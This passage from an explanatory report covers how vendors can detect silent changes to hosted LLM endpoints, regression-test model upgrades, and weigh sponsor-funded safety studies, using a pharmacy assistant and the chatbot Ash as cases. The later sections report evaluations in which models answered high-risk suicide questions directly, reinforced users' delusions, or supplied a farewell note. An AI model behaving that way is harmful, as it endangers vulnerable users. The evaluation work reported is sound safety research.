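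They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints:

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Changes per endpoint per year | Combined years of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
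| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 0.86 | 42.8 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models, partly because companies that host such models ran most of the endpoints in the sample. But the result should worry a vendor that chose an open-weight model for its stability and pays another company to run it. The host can still change the serving software or the precision at which it stores the weights.

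OpenAI's record is good but limited evidence of stability. By the rule of three, no changes in 6.9 years of combined tracking is compatible with up to 3 ÷ 6.9 = 0.43 large changes per endpoint per year, well below the rate at Fireworks. However, this calculation treats OpenAI's endpoints as independent, and one software update could affect many of them at once. Azure's four endpoints provide too little data for a useful rate, since two changes in 1.6 years are compatible with anything from about 0.15 to 4.5 a year. At least one of those two changes was on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so a vendor has to monitor the platform it uses.

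Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real, because there was no independent record of what the providers had changed. Chauvin and colleagues asked several of them about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The strict threshold makes false alarms less likely, but it also means the study probably missed many smaller changes.

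The study did not track the services that Anthropic and Google run themselves. An hourly probe could also miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's misrouting bug affected 0.8% of requests, such a probe would have reached a wrong server about once every five days.

### Services that return only text

Many vendors can't use log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent a request to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Support can also depend on the model and its settings. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports that these models return log probabilities only when reasoning is switched off, and not when the output has to follow a fixed format. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user describes a request that works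 on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5.4-mini.

Model equality testing needs only the text of the replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts from two sources, or from one source at two times. They measure how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which both have the same character. The test then compares similarity within each group to similarity between the groups:

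D = (average within A) + (average within B) − 2 × (average between A and B)

If two replies from the same group match at 20 positions on average, and two from different groups match at 14, D is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. With no change, D would be close to zero. A permutation test again shows whether chance could explain the result.

In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of catching changes such as lower-precision weights or a hidden watermark. Its AUC in the later comparison was lower, at 0.670, because many of those changes were tiny. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. They found that 11 gave different output from Meta's published weights, and some differed as much as a different model would. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the company had no part in the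 research.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found something similar by asking models for one-word answers, such as a random number. In 10 of 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, the answers differed more than he would expect if both served the same model.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that equality testing usually had less than a 20% chance of detecting lower-precision versions of smaller models. It also found large differences between copies of the same model, which it attributes to differences in serving software, and concludes that nobody can fully trust the test's result. This is a strong objection if a customer wants to prove that a provider swapped the model. It matters less to the pharmacy firm, which would compare a service's current behaviour with its past behaviour and wants to detect software changes too.

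### Questions on a knife edge

Equality testing is expensive to run every hour because most prompts reveal little about whether the model has changed. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for more informative prompts, where the top two candidates for the first token are so nearly tied that rounding makes the answer vary even at temperature zero. A slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same first token every time.

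To find these prompts, the method sends very short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then picks five, records 50 answers to each, and later compares three new answers to each with that record. If each prompt's answers split evenly between two options, an unchanged model will give three matching answers to any one prompt a quarter of the time. It will do so for all five only about once in 1,000 checks (0.25⁵), so matching answers on all five suggest a change.

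The method reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine small models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. It found usable prompts on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier trial, it checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint per year. That is almost three times the rate in the log-probability study, but the endpoints and the threshold differed.

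Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight. On 29 January 2026 the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. A vendor that hadn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old name and received answers from a model it had never tested.

The method works best at temperature zero, which the latest version of Anthropic's API doesn't let a vendor request. It fails if the model reasons before it answers and the provider hides the reasoning, because the vendor never sees the first token.

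A cruder test works on recent commercial models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. They ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers to each question. An audit cost $0.048 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $0.035 for GPT-6 Sol. For these two models and two others, the audit gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time.

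The 99.5% figure is a poor measure of false alarms, because 15 of every 16 comparisons involved a swapped model. A test that raised a false alarm in 5% of honest cases could still score 99.7%, but if run daily it would raise about 18 false alarms a year. The figure also applies only to complete swaps. The audit sometimes detected changed instructions or settings as well. That makes it harder to prove fraud but helps a vendor that wants to know about any change.

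### A routine for a small firm

The pharmacy firm should record its baseline on the day it tests configuration 14, so that the safety results and the later comparisons refer to the same model. If its provider returns log probabilities, the firm can send "x" every hour. Otherwise it can use tied prompts, or ask the multiple-choice questions once a day. The probes should use the same platform and model identifier as the product but leave out the firm's instructions and leaflets, so that an alarm indicates a change by the provider rather than an edit by the firm.

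Most alarms will be false if the threshold is loose. An hourly check runs 8,760 times a year, so if it raises a false alarm once in 1,000 tests, the firm would get about nine false alarms a year. At the field study's rate of 0.86 real changes a year, that is about ten false alarms for every real change. The firm can rule out most of them by sending another 48 probes over the next hour, which costs less than a tenth of a cent. It should also compare each period with both the previous day and the original baseline, because a series of small shifts might never trigger an alarm in day-to-day comparisons.

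*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to limit false alarms. The system adds up evidence from successive checks, each of 800 short requests, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In controlled trials it detected a new model or new serving software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. One alarm in December 2025 led the hosting company Parasail to confirm that it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed. At another host, DeepInfra, almost every check on one model set off an alarm. A vendor using such a host would learn little from another alarm and should probably switch hosts.

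A confirmed alarm shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming tasks, their measure of how much the endpoints differed explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. Parasail's new hardware may have affected no customer. The pharmacy firm therefore needs a targeted safety suite that it can run the same day, perhaps 60 of its cases, which a pharmacist can grade in two hours. Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out cases whose results are unlikely to change, since they add cost without helping to detect a decline. The firm would therefore choose misspelt drug names, indirect descriptions and long conversations over questions the assistant has never come close to getting wrong.

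Suppose eight of the 60 results flip, and seven of them get worse. If the change had no overall effect, each flip would be as likely to be an improvement as a decline, and seven or more of the eight would be declines only 3.5% of the time. But a single repeatable failure is enough reason for the firm to act if, for example, the assistant now tells a pharmacist that simvastatin and clarithromycin are safe together.

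The firm should decide beforehand who receives the alarm and what that person may switch off. If the targeted cases reveal a new danger, the firm can withhold the model's replies and show only the fixed warnings from its lookup table, or move to the second provider it has already tested. Otherwise, it can keep the assistant running while it investigates. The firm also has to decide separately how large a decline it will accept, as it does before replacing a model on purpose.

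In both situations the firm should suspend its published claim, because the claim assumes that the provider has kept the snapshot unchanged. Passing the 60 cases isn't enough to reinstate the claim. Even if they were a random sample, 60 clean results would only put an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate, and the firm chose these cases for their difficulty. It has to rerun all 300 cases, which takes a pharmacist ten hours. With roughly one real change a year, an eight-person firm can manage that.

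The firm can't assume that nothing has changed just because the probe detects no change. A provider could tighten a safety filter so that the assistant refuses questions about overdoses, while the reply to "x" stayed the same. A change that shortened replies could cut off a warning in the second sentence without affecting the first token. The firm should therefore log refusals and reply lengths, and run its 60 targeted cases every month whatever the probe shows.

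## Testing a new model version before switching

When a provider announces that it will retire a model, the pharmacy firm has to replace it by a fixed date. Until then the old version still works, so the firm can put the same question to both models and compare the replies. OpenAI recommends replacements for the models it retires, but it doesn't know whether a replacement will still warn a pharmacist about combining simvastatin and clarithromycin, so the firm has to test that itself.

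### New failures behind a better score

A newer model will usually answer more questions correctly, but it may fail some that the old one handled well. Each of these cases is a negative flip. Yan and colleagues introduced a measure of negative flips for classifiers in 2021, and Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, applied it to language models:

negative flip rate = cases that only the old version got right ÷ all cases

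Researchers adapted successive open-weight models to the same tasks. Between Llama 1 and Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, barely changed, from 72.74% to 72.91%. But the negative flip rate, the share of answers that went from right to wrong, was 10.27%. About 10.44% must therefore have gone from wrong to right, so about one answer in five flipped. Larger improvements came with fewer new failures. From Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, accuracy on the same test rose by eight points and 3.09% of answers went from right to wrong.

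Extra training that pulled the new model towards the old one's answers cut negative flips by up to 40%. A vendor that rents its model can't do this, because the method requires access to the weights. The flip rates may not apply to such a vendor either, because Echterhoff and colleagues retrained a small add-on for each model version, and that retraining could have caused some of the flips.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied a situation closer to the pharmacy firm's. They asked five OpenAI models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, to label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They treated every pair of models as a possible upgrade and compared each pair on two sets of comments, using four versions of the instructions, for a total of 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of them. In 29 of the 33 where it rose, the newer model still got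 at least one comment wrong that the older one had got right.

The new failures were mostly on toxic discussions, where they mattered most. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of a set from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but 90% of the new failures. Many of the failures were also far from borderline, as the model gave the same label in all 20 repeated runs for 63.8% of them. The pharmacy firm can therefore use 60 difficult cases to check for a silent change, but it should run its whole suite before an upgrade.

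The wording of the instructions also mattered. When OpenAI replaced the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 with the June version, accuracy on one set of comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest instructions, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with instructions that included examples. A vendor that tests a new model only with its existing instructions might reject one that only needed different wording. If the vendor rewrites the instructions, it should test them on cases it didn't use while rewriting.

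These models are now obsolete and the task was narrow, so 47 declines in 80 comparisons is a poor guide to how often upgrades cause harm today. But the comparisons still show that average performance can rise while a product gets worse at the task its customers depend on.

### Contracts, categories and gates

Ma and colleagues recommend testing groups of similar cases separately. The framework that Chishti and colleagues published in April 2026 turns this into a procedure with three parts:

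- A production contract lists what the product must do, with a measurable limit for each requirement.
- A risk-category suite groups the test cases by the kind of harm, runs each case several times and scores each group separately.
- A compatibility gate compares the scores with the limits and blocks the update if any group falls short.

If the gate blocks an update, the vendor reviews the failures. It can then rewrite its instructions, change the workflow or activate a fallback, and test again. In Chishti and colleagues' example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, including some mandatory ones. It must also format its output correctly every time and commit no security violations.

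The pharmacy firm could write this contract:

| Risk category | Cases | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Listed interactions | 300 | No missed warnings |
| Children's doses | 100 | At most 5 wrong answers, none of them a dangerous overdose |
| Questions the leaflets don't answer | 100 | At most 8 invented passages |
| Harmless drug pairs | 100 | At most 12 false warnings |

The contract has to specify the number of test cases. A model could meet a requirement of "no security violations" by passing 20 tests, but that result is compatible with a violation rate of up to 14%. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set their limits by intuition, and that nobody yet has a principled way to decide whether a test suite covers enough.

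Testing a new model version before switching can block an update only if the vendor can keep using the old version. It can't do so if it calls the model through an alias that the provider redirects to new versions, or once the provider has retired the old snapshot.

Chishti and colleagues tried their method on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 programming prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran each one by hand three to five times in Claude's web interface. Authentication and database functions stayed stable, but structured output often changed. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Haiku 3.5 added explanations when prompts asked for code only. A person could work around any of these changes, but software that reads the output might fail.

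The trial illustrates the method but doesn't measure how common regressions are. Chishti and colleagues chose prompts they expected to cause trouble, and they describe the failures without giving rates. With about eight prompts in each category, even a perfect score would leave an upper bound of 31% on the failure rate. Some replies also passed in one run and failed in the next, so a few of the differences between models may be due to chance. Some comparisons were between a small model and a large one, a bigger change than most upgrades.

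### Running both versions

For its own upgrade, the pharmacy firm can follow these steps:

1. Save the old version's replies, grades and full configuration.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same cases in the same week, changing nothing else.
3. Have a pharmacist grade both sets without knowing which version wrote which reply.
4. Compare the results in each risk category with the contract.
5. Review every negative flip.
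6. Release the new version to a few users, and keep a way back until the provider withdraws the old one.

Running the old version again is worthwhile even though the firm has its results from March, because those results may have been lucky. An assistant that misses 0.5% of listed interactions has a 22% chance of passing all 300 cases, and on a second run it would miss one or two on average. If the March score was lucky, an equally good new model would probably look worse by comparison.

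The provider may also have changed something since March. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a study of how chatbots respond to delusional users, tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Running both versions in the same week makes such a change less likely to distort the comparison.

The saved replies become valuable after the old version closes, because the firm can regrade them but can no longer produce new ones. It couldn't regrade from a list of passes and failures alone. At two minutes a reply, grading 600 replies from each of the two versions takes 40 hours, a working week for one pharmacist.

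### Counting the flips

Suppose the comparison comes out like this:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 565 | 12 |
| Old version fails | 3 | 20 |

The old version fails 23 cases and the new one fails 32. Because both versions answered the same questions, the firm can use McNemar's test, which leaves out the 585 cases where the result stayed the same. If the firm compared only the totals, as though the versions had answered different questions, it would find that a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.21).

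If the versions were equally good, the chance that 12 or more of the 15 flips would be new failures is

(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁵ = 576 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 0.0176

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.035, so the new version is probably worse on cases like these. The evidence would be much weaker if eight of the 12 new failures were rewordings of one question.

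Now suppose that a different new model fails exactly as many cases as the old one:

| Risk category | Old failures | New failures | Newly fail | Newly pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed interactions | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Children's doses | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Questions the leaflets don't answer | 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless drug pairs | 11 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 23 | 23 | 9 | 9 |

Both versions pass 96.2% of the suite, and McNemar's test on the totals shows no difference. The new model is better in three categories, but it misses six of 300 listed interactions. That would mean about four missed warnings a month, and the contract allows none, so the gate blocks the update.

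The firm shouldn't wait for statistical significance before it blocks an update. If the new model had missed five interactions instead of six, the p-value for that category would have been 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05, but a pharmacist would still have received five wrong answers. McNemar's test can help judge whether two versions differ in general, but the contract has to specify how good the new one must be for release.

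### Reviewing each new failure

Ma and colleagues consider it impractical to treat every prediction as a separate test because so many of them change. In their study, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong, which would be 109 in a set of 1,000 comments. The pharmacy firm has only nine new failures, which a pharmacist can read in less than half an hour.

She should start by running each one ten more times on both versions. If the old model passes all ten and the new one passes four, the decline is real. If both pass nine, the flip was probably chance, but it revealed a fault that both versions share.

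Next, she should look for what the failures have in common. Perhaps all six missed interactions involve a brand name. The firm can then write 30 new questions with brand names to see how widespread the fault is. It might fix the fault by adding a line to the instructions or a list of brand names to the search. Some apparent failures may come from the firm's own filter rejecting a new layout.

Cases that both versions get wrong are also worth checking. Echterhoff and colleagues point out that users learn to work around a model's mistakes and may be confused when it makes different ones. If pharmacists know that the assistant mixes up two strengths of a children's syrup, they will check those answers. This won't protect them if the new version handles the syrup correctly but mixes up two strengths of an eye drop. The firm should therefore tell its customers which known errors have changed.

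### Three versions of GPT-5

Stamatis and colleagues compared Ash with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in January 2026, and their results also show how OpenAI's models differed from each other. They used four published tests:

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers to five high-risk questions about suicide | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Harmful replies to ten prompts about self-harm and suicide | 12% | 44% | 29% |
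| Unsafe replies to plainly dangerous requests about self-harm and eating disorders | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe replies in a scripted conversation about suicide | 0% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Clinicians had rated the five questions in the first row as high risk, and each model answered every question 100 times. The rate of direct answers more than doubled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.2 reversed only half of that rise. A vendor that used only the last two tests would have seen almost no difference between the versions, so a regression suite needs some cases that the old version sometimes fails.

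The second test mostly supports the first, but its figures for GPT-5.2 are unreliable because the printed percentages don't match the test statistics, a problem the first test doesn't have. The statistic for the 29% rate fits a rate of about 32%, which would not change the order. On the prompts about eating disorders and drugs, the statistics imply that GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1, but the percentages show the opposite.

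Even so, the jump from 33.6% to 78.8% doesn't show that products became more dangerous when they moved to GPT-5.1. The test had only five questions, and repeating them doesn't make up for that. Stamatis and colleagues gave the OpenAI models no system instructions, whereas a vendor would normally tell the model how to handle a user in crisis. They also left reasoning effort at its default, which OpenAI had lowered between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The lower setting may explain some of the jump, although a vendor that used the default would have seen the same change.

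Most of the authors work for Slingshot, which competes with general-purpose chatbots and benefits if they look unsafe. This gives more reason to doubt Ash's lead than the differences among three OpenAI models, since Slingshot had no obvious interest in making one of those models look worse than another.

A direct answer can be harmless, because the grading instructions count a reply as direct even if it gives only a general fact, withholds the specifics and recommends a crisis line. A vendor that aimed only to reduce direct answers could also end up with an unhelpful product. Ash answered only 5.25% of the lowest-risk questions directly, and most of those questions asked for public statistics.

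Other research is more favourable to GPT-5.2. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) tested how five models respond to a delusional user over a long conversation. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*, GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs and tried to steer the user away from his delusion. A model can handle delusions well and still answer more high-risk questions directly than its predecessor did, so a mental health vendor's test suite needs to include both delusional conversations and high-risk questions.

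### When the judge changes too

Stamatis and colleagues used GPT-4o as their LLM judge. OpenAI will have removed that model and GPT-5's August 2025 snapshot from its API by mid-January 2027, and Digital Matters' *The Next OpenAI API Shutoff* (2026) gives 1 April 2027 as the shutoff date for GPT-5.1. Anyone repeating the comparison after that would no longer have access to the judge or to two of the three models compared.

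A firm that changes its judge at the same time as its model can miss a decline in the quality of replies. Suppose the old model gives bad replies in 4% of cases and the old judge catches 90% of them, so the firm records a failure rate of 3.6%. The new model gives bad replies in 6% of cases, but the new judge catches only 60% of them. The firm would again record 3.6% and conclude that nothing had changed, although the rate of bad replies had risen by half.

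To avoid this, the firm should use the same judge for both versions. If the old judge is about to be retired, the new judge can regrade the saved replies from the old model. A pharmacist should also check the judge on a sample of replies from each version.

Published scores can be hard to compare. October Health's mental health companion, Luna, passed 99 of 100 scripted cases in the company's older test and 100 of 100 in its newer one, but the higher score is no evidence that Luna became safer. The older test sent its messages through the production software, while the newer one left out parts of the live product, including Luna's memory of earlier messages and the delivery of its emergency screen. The extra pass could also be luck. In the newer test, one GPT-5.6 model wrote the replies and another was the main judge, so both might miss the same problems.

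### The danger of staying on an old version

All this work could tempt a vendor to stay on an old model until it is shut down, which is often long after consumers have lost access to it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 13 February 2026 as the date when GPT-4o left ChatGPT, but the API will offer it for another eleven months. A vendor could keep selling a product built on it during that time.

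The best evidence against waiting comes from Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published an evaluation of 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Its researchers simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 157 invented users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours that the researchers had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

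The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users reach another person. A mental health vendor that stayed on GPT-4o to avoid the risks of an upgrade would have taken a much larger risk by staying.

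The simulated users included many difficult edge cases, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. Transluce also cautions that it could test the older models only through the API, and that they may have behaved differently in the apps most people used. This matters less to a vendor, which uses the API too. Transluce found that the current apps were generally no safer than the API except for their banners with crisis resources, which a vendor has to build itself.

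This is consistent with the GPT-5 comparison, because Transluce looked at more than two years of development, while the three GPT-5 versions were consecutive. Models can improve a great deal over several generations and still get worse in some respects from one version to the next. The newest models also vary widely, so a vendor leaving GPT-4o could choose a replacement with a rate of 2% or 36%.

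The newer models still have faults that a simple test would miss. Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on the evaluation, describes replies that encourage the user to seek support but also supply the farewell note she asked for. A test that checked only for mention of a crisis line would pass them. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports on separate research in which chatbots were good at recognizing distress but often failed to refer people to help.

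A small mental health vendor can build on Transluce's work, because Transluce has released its transcripts, invented users and scoring rules. The vendor would still have to test its own product with those users.

### Switching over

A new model that passes the gate has not yet answered questions from real customers. Before switching, the pharmacy firm can send real questions to both versions, show pharmacists only the old version's replies and store the new ones for grading. In a month this would cover about 200 dangerous conversations without exposing anyone to the new model's mistakes. It would add roughly another $360 to the monthly bill if the new model cost the same as the old one. The method works less well for long conversations, because the pharmacist's later messages respond to what the old model wrote.

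The next step is a release to a few pharmacies. If they account for 5% of conversations, the new version will handle about 1,000 a month, ten of which will involve a dangerous interaction. If it missed one such interaction in 20, the chance of seeing at least one miss among those ten would be only 40%. A small release therefore can't confirm the safety claim. It is meant to reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as slow replies, unexpected refusals or a layout that hides the warning on a pharmacy's screen.

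During the release, the firm needs to be able to return to configuration 14 within minutes. To do this, it needs to keep the old instructions, filters and search index as well as the old model's identifier, and practise switching back beforehand. It should also decide in advance what will trigger the switch back. Sensible triggers would include one confirmed miss of a listed interaction or a doubling of refusals.

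The schedule is tight but possible with 60 days' notice, the minimum Anthropic promises for publicly released models. The firm could spend one week on the comparison, one on repairs and fresh test cases, two on hidden trials with real questions, and two on the small release. That would leave 18 days in which every pharmacy used the new version while the old one was still available. About 120 dangerous conversations would take place in that time. A firm that switched on the last day could not return to the old version when the first complaint arrived.

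If the new model still misses listed interactions when the provider retires the old one, the firm shouldn't relax the contract to meet the deadline. It can fall back on its second provider or its lookup table instead. If the upgrade succeeds, the assistant becomes configuration 15, which needs its own dated claim.

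## Publishing safety evidence

A pharmacy chain considering the assistant sees only what the firm chooses to publish, not its test logs, and everyone who worked on that publication earns a living from the product. If the chain ignored such evidence, it would often have none, because few outsiders have the access or the motive to test a product from an eight-person company. The chain therefore has to decide how much weight to give an interested party's results.

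### What sponsorship does to results

Medicine has the longest record of this problem. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Between them the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The ratios below show how often sponsored studies had each feature, relative to the others:

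| Feature | Ratio | 95% range | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 60% of other studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of sponsored studies did. The last row suggests that a reader should trust a sponsor's numbers more than its summary of them.

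The row on harms matters most for a safety claim, but it is the least certain. Sponsored studies might be anywhere from a third less likely to almost three times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on harms. The review therefore provides good evidence that sponsored studies make products look more effective, but leaves open whether those studies also make products look safer.

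A buyer can't remove this bias by checking a study's methods. Sponsored studies were no worse than others at random allocation, follow-up or reporting all their planned outcomes, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane concludes that the bias comes from something the standard checks miss. For example, a sponsor might compare its product with a weak rival. Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation, since a company has reason to pay for trials of products that already look promising.

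A favourable result from a sponsored study is still evidence that a product works, but it is weaker evidence than one from an independent study. Suppose half of all products work, and independent studies give favourable results for 90% of those that work and 30% of those that don't. A favourable independent study then raises a buyer's confidence from 50% to 75%. If sponsored studies give favourable results for 95% of the products that work and 57% of those that don't, which fits the ratio of 1.27, a favourable result raises the buyer's confidence only to 62%.

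More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding (92%) favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding (80%). Heavily cited trials may include more successes than trials in general. The study's table lists only 5 of the 409 trials as having made their data available.

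None of this research concerns chatbots, where the bias could be larger. A drug trial takes years and must satisfy a regulator, while a chatbot vendor can run a test ten times in an afternoon and publish the best run. Weak studies can also sound impressive in a sales pitch. Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) describes a chatbot for schools whose maker had data from 40 or 50 students out of 3,000, and no control group. The students' distress had fallen slightly after one month but not after three. A journal published the study, so the company could tell schools that it had peer-reviewed evidence.

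### The study that called Ash safe

Slingshot AI, the maker of the mental health chatbot Ash, has published far more than most vendors. In *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults who used Ash between May and September 2025. All had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety at the start. After six weeks, their depression and anxiety scores had each improved by about 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large effect.

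The study had no control group, so nobody knows how many participants would have improved without Ash. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many feel better a few weeks later whatever they do. The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study* adds that 36% of participants were taking psychiatric medication, 24% were in psychotherapy, and 47% did not complete all the questionnaires. The newsletter's writer, a disclosed consultant for Slingshot, shows that an author with a conflict of interest can still describe a study's limits accurately.

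The word "safe" in the title rests on two results. Ash's safety system flagged 76 sessions, about 1% of the total, and a clinician confirmed that the user had received crisis information in every one. But clinicians reviewed only flagged sessions, so if the system had missed a suicidal user, the researchers would have counted that session among the 99% without a problem. They also excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts serious enough to need immediate referral, so the study provides little evidence about the users for whom safety matters most.

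The other result came from a test that sent ten prompts about delusions, suicidal thoughts and similar problems to the model 100 times each. The model gave 123 bad replies out of 1,000, and the safety system blocked all of them. If those replies were independent, the upper bound on the safety system's failure rate would be about 2.4%. But they came from at most ten prompts, and counting each prompt once raises the bound to 26%.

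Journalists noticed the gap between Slingshot's evidence and its claim. In *Therapy chatbot study lands with a thud*, a newsletter from the health news site STAT, Aguilar (2025) reports the company's statement that its safety system had worked 100% of the time. The experts he consulted called the study an important step but thought the safety tests were less comprehensive than Slingshot suggested. ClearHealthCosts (2026), a news site about medical prices, quotes STAT's longer report, in which experts described the safety evaluation as "rudimentary".

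Slingshot continued to defend Ash. One of its psychologists told an FDA hearing that more than 70% of users felt less lonely and that such products offer "enormous benefit at low risk", according to The Star's *Are AI therapy chatbots safe to use?* (2025). Slingshot's slides, which the FDA published, disclose that the psychologist is paid by the company and holds a stake in it. The 70% figure comes from the study with New York University, which covered a small part of the user base. Of the 1,808 user records the researchers reviewed, only 17% met the study's conditions and had enough follow-up data.

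A university's name on such a study doesn't make it independent. In a later revision, Hull and colleagues state that three of the five authors are current or former employees of Slingshot. Of the other two, one holds advisor shares and one has received a research grant from the company.

The revision is more cautious in other ways. Its title now calls the study a pilot and no longer says the product is safe. The original analysis assumed that people who stopped answering were much like those who continued and had given similar earlier answers. When the researchers dropped that assumption, the share of users who didn't respond to Ash rose from 48% to 57%. A buyer who read only the first version would have had too favourable a view of the product.

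Two later studies of Ash still lack a randomly chosen control group, which a larger sample can't make up for. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 new users for four weeks. They found small improvements in sleep, relationships and life satisfaction, and no rise in inflated self-perception, a possible harm of flattering chatbots. But they included only people who answered the survey at both the start and the end, so users who disliked the app and left are missing. Half of those included had used Ash on at least 19 of the 28 days. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compares active users with people who registered but didn't use the app, and rules out any conclusion about cause because the two groups had selected themselves.

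### An audit of 20,000 conversations

The audit Slingshot released in January 2026 is much stronger evidence about safety because it looked for failures the app's own safety system had missed. Stamatis and colleagues drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. An LLM judge checked each one four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations the judge had flagged but the app's separate risk classifier had not.

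| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, out of four, needed for a flag | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Those the classifier had already caught | 300 | 156 |
| Those the clinicians reviewed | 276 | 68 |
| Those in which clinicians confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed cases in which Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-harm rather than suicide. One user wrote only "SH", in the last message of the conversation. Another promised Ash they would contact someone, but Ash didn't give a hotline number. In the third conversation, Ash helped a user resist an urge to cut herself, again without mentioning crisis services. She had received information about them a week earlier.

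Three failures among the 800 flagged conversations give a rate of 0.38%. Stamatis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the true rate, because the clinicians did not review conversations that the judge had passed. If a user described self-harm in a private code that neither the judge nor the classifier recognised, the audit would have counted the conversation as harmless. This could easily happen. The classifier missed later messages from one user who referred to self-harm through shapes and colours, although Ash interpreted them correctly and offered help.

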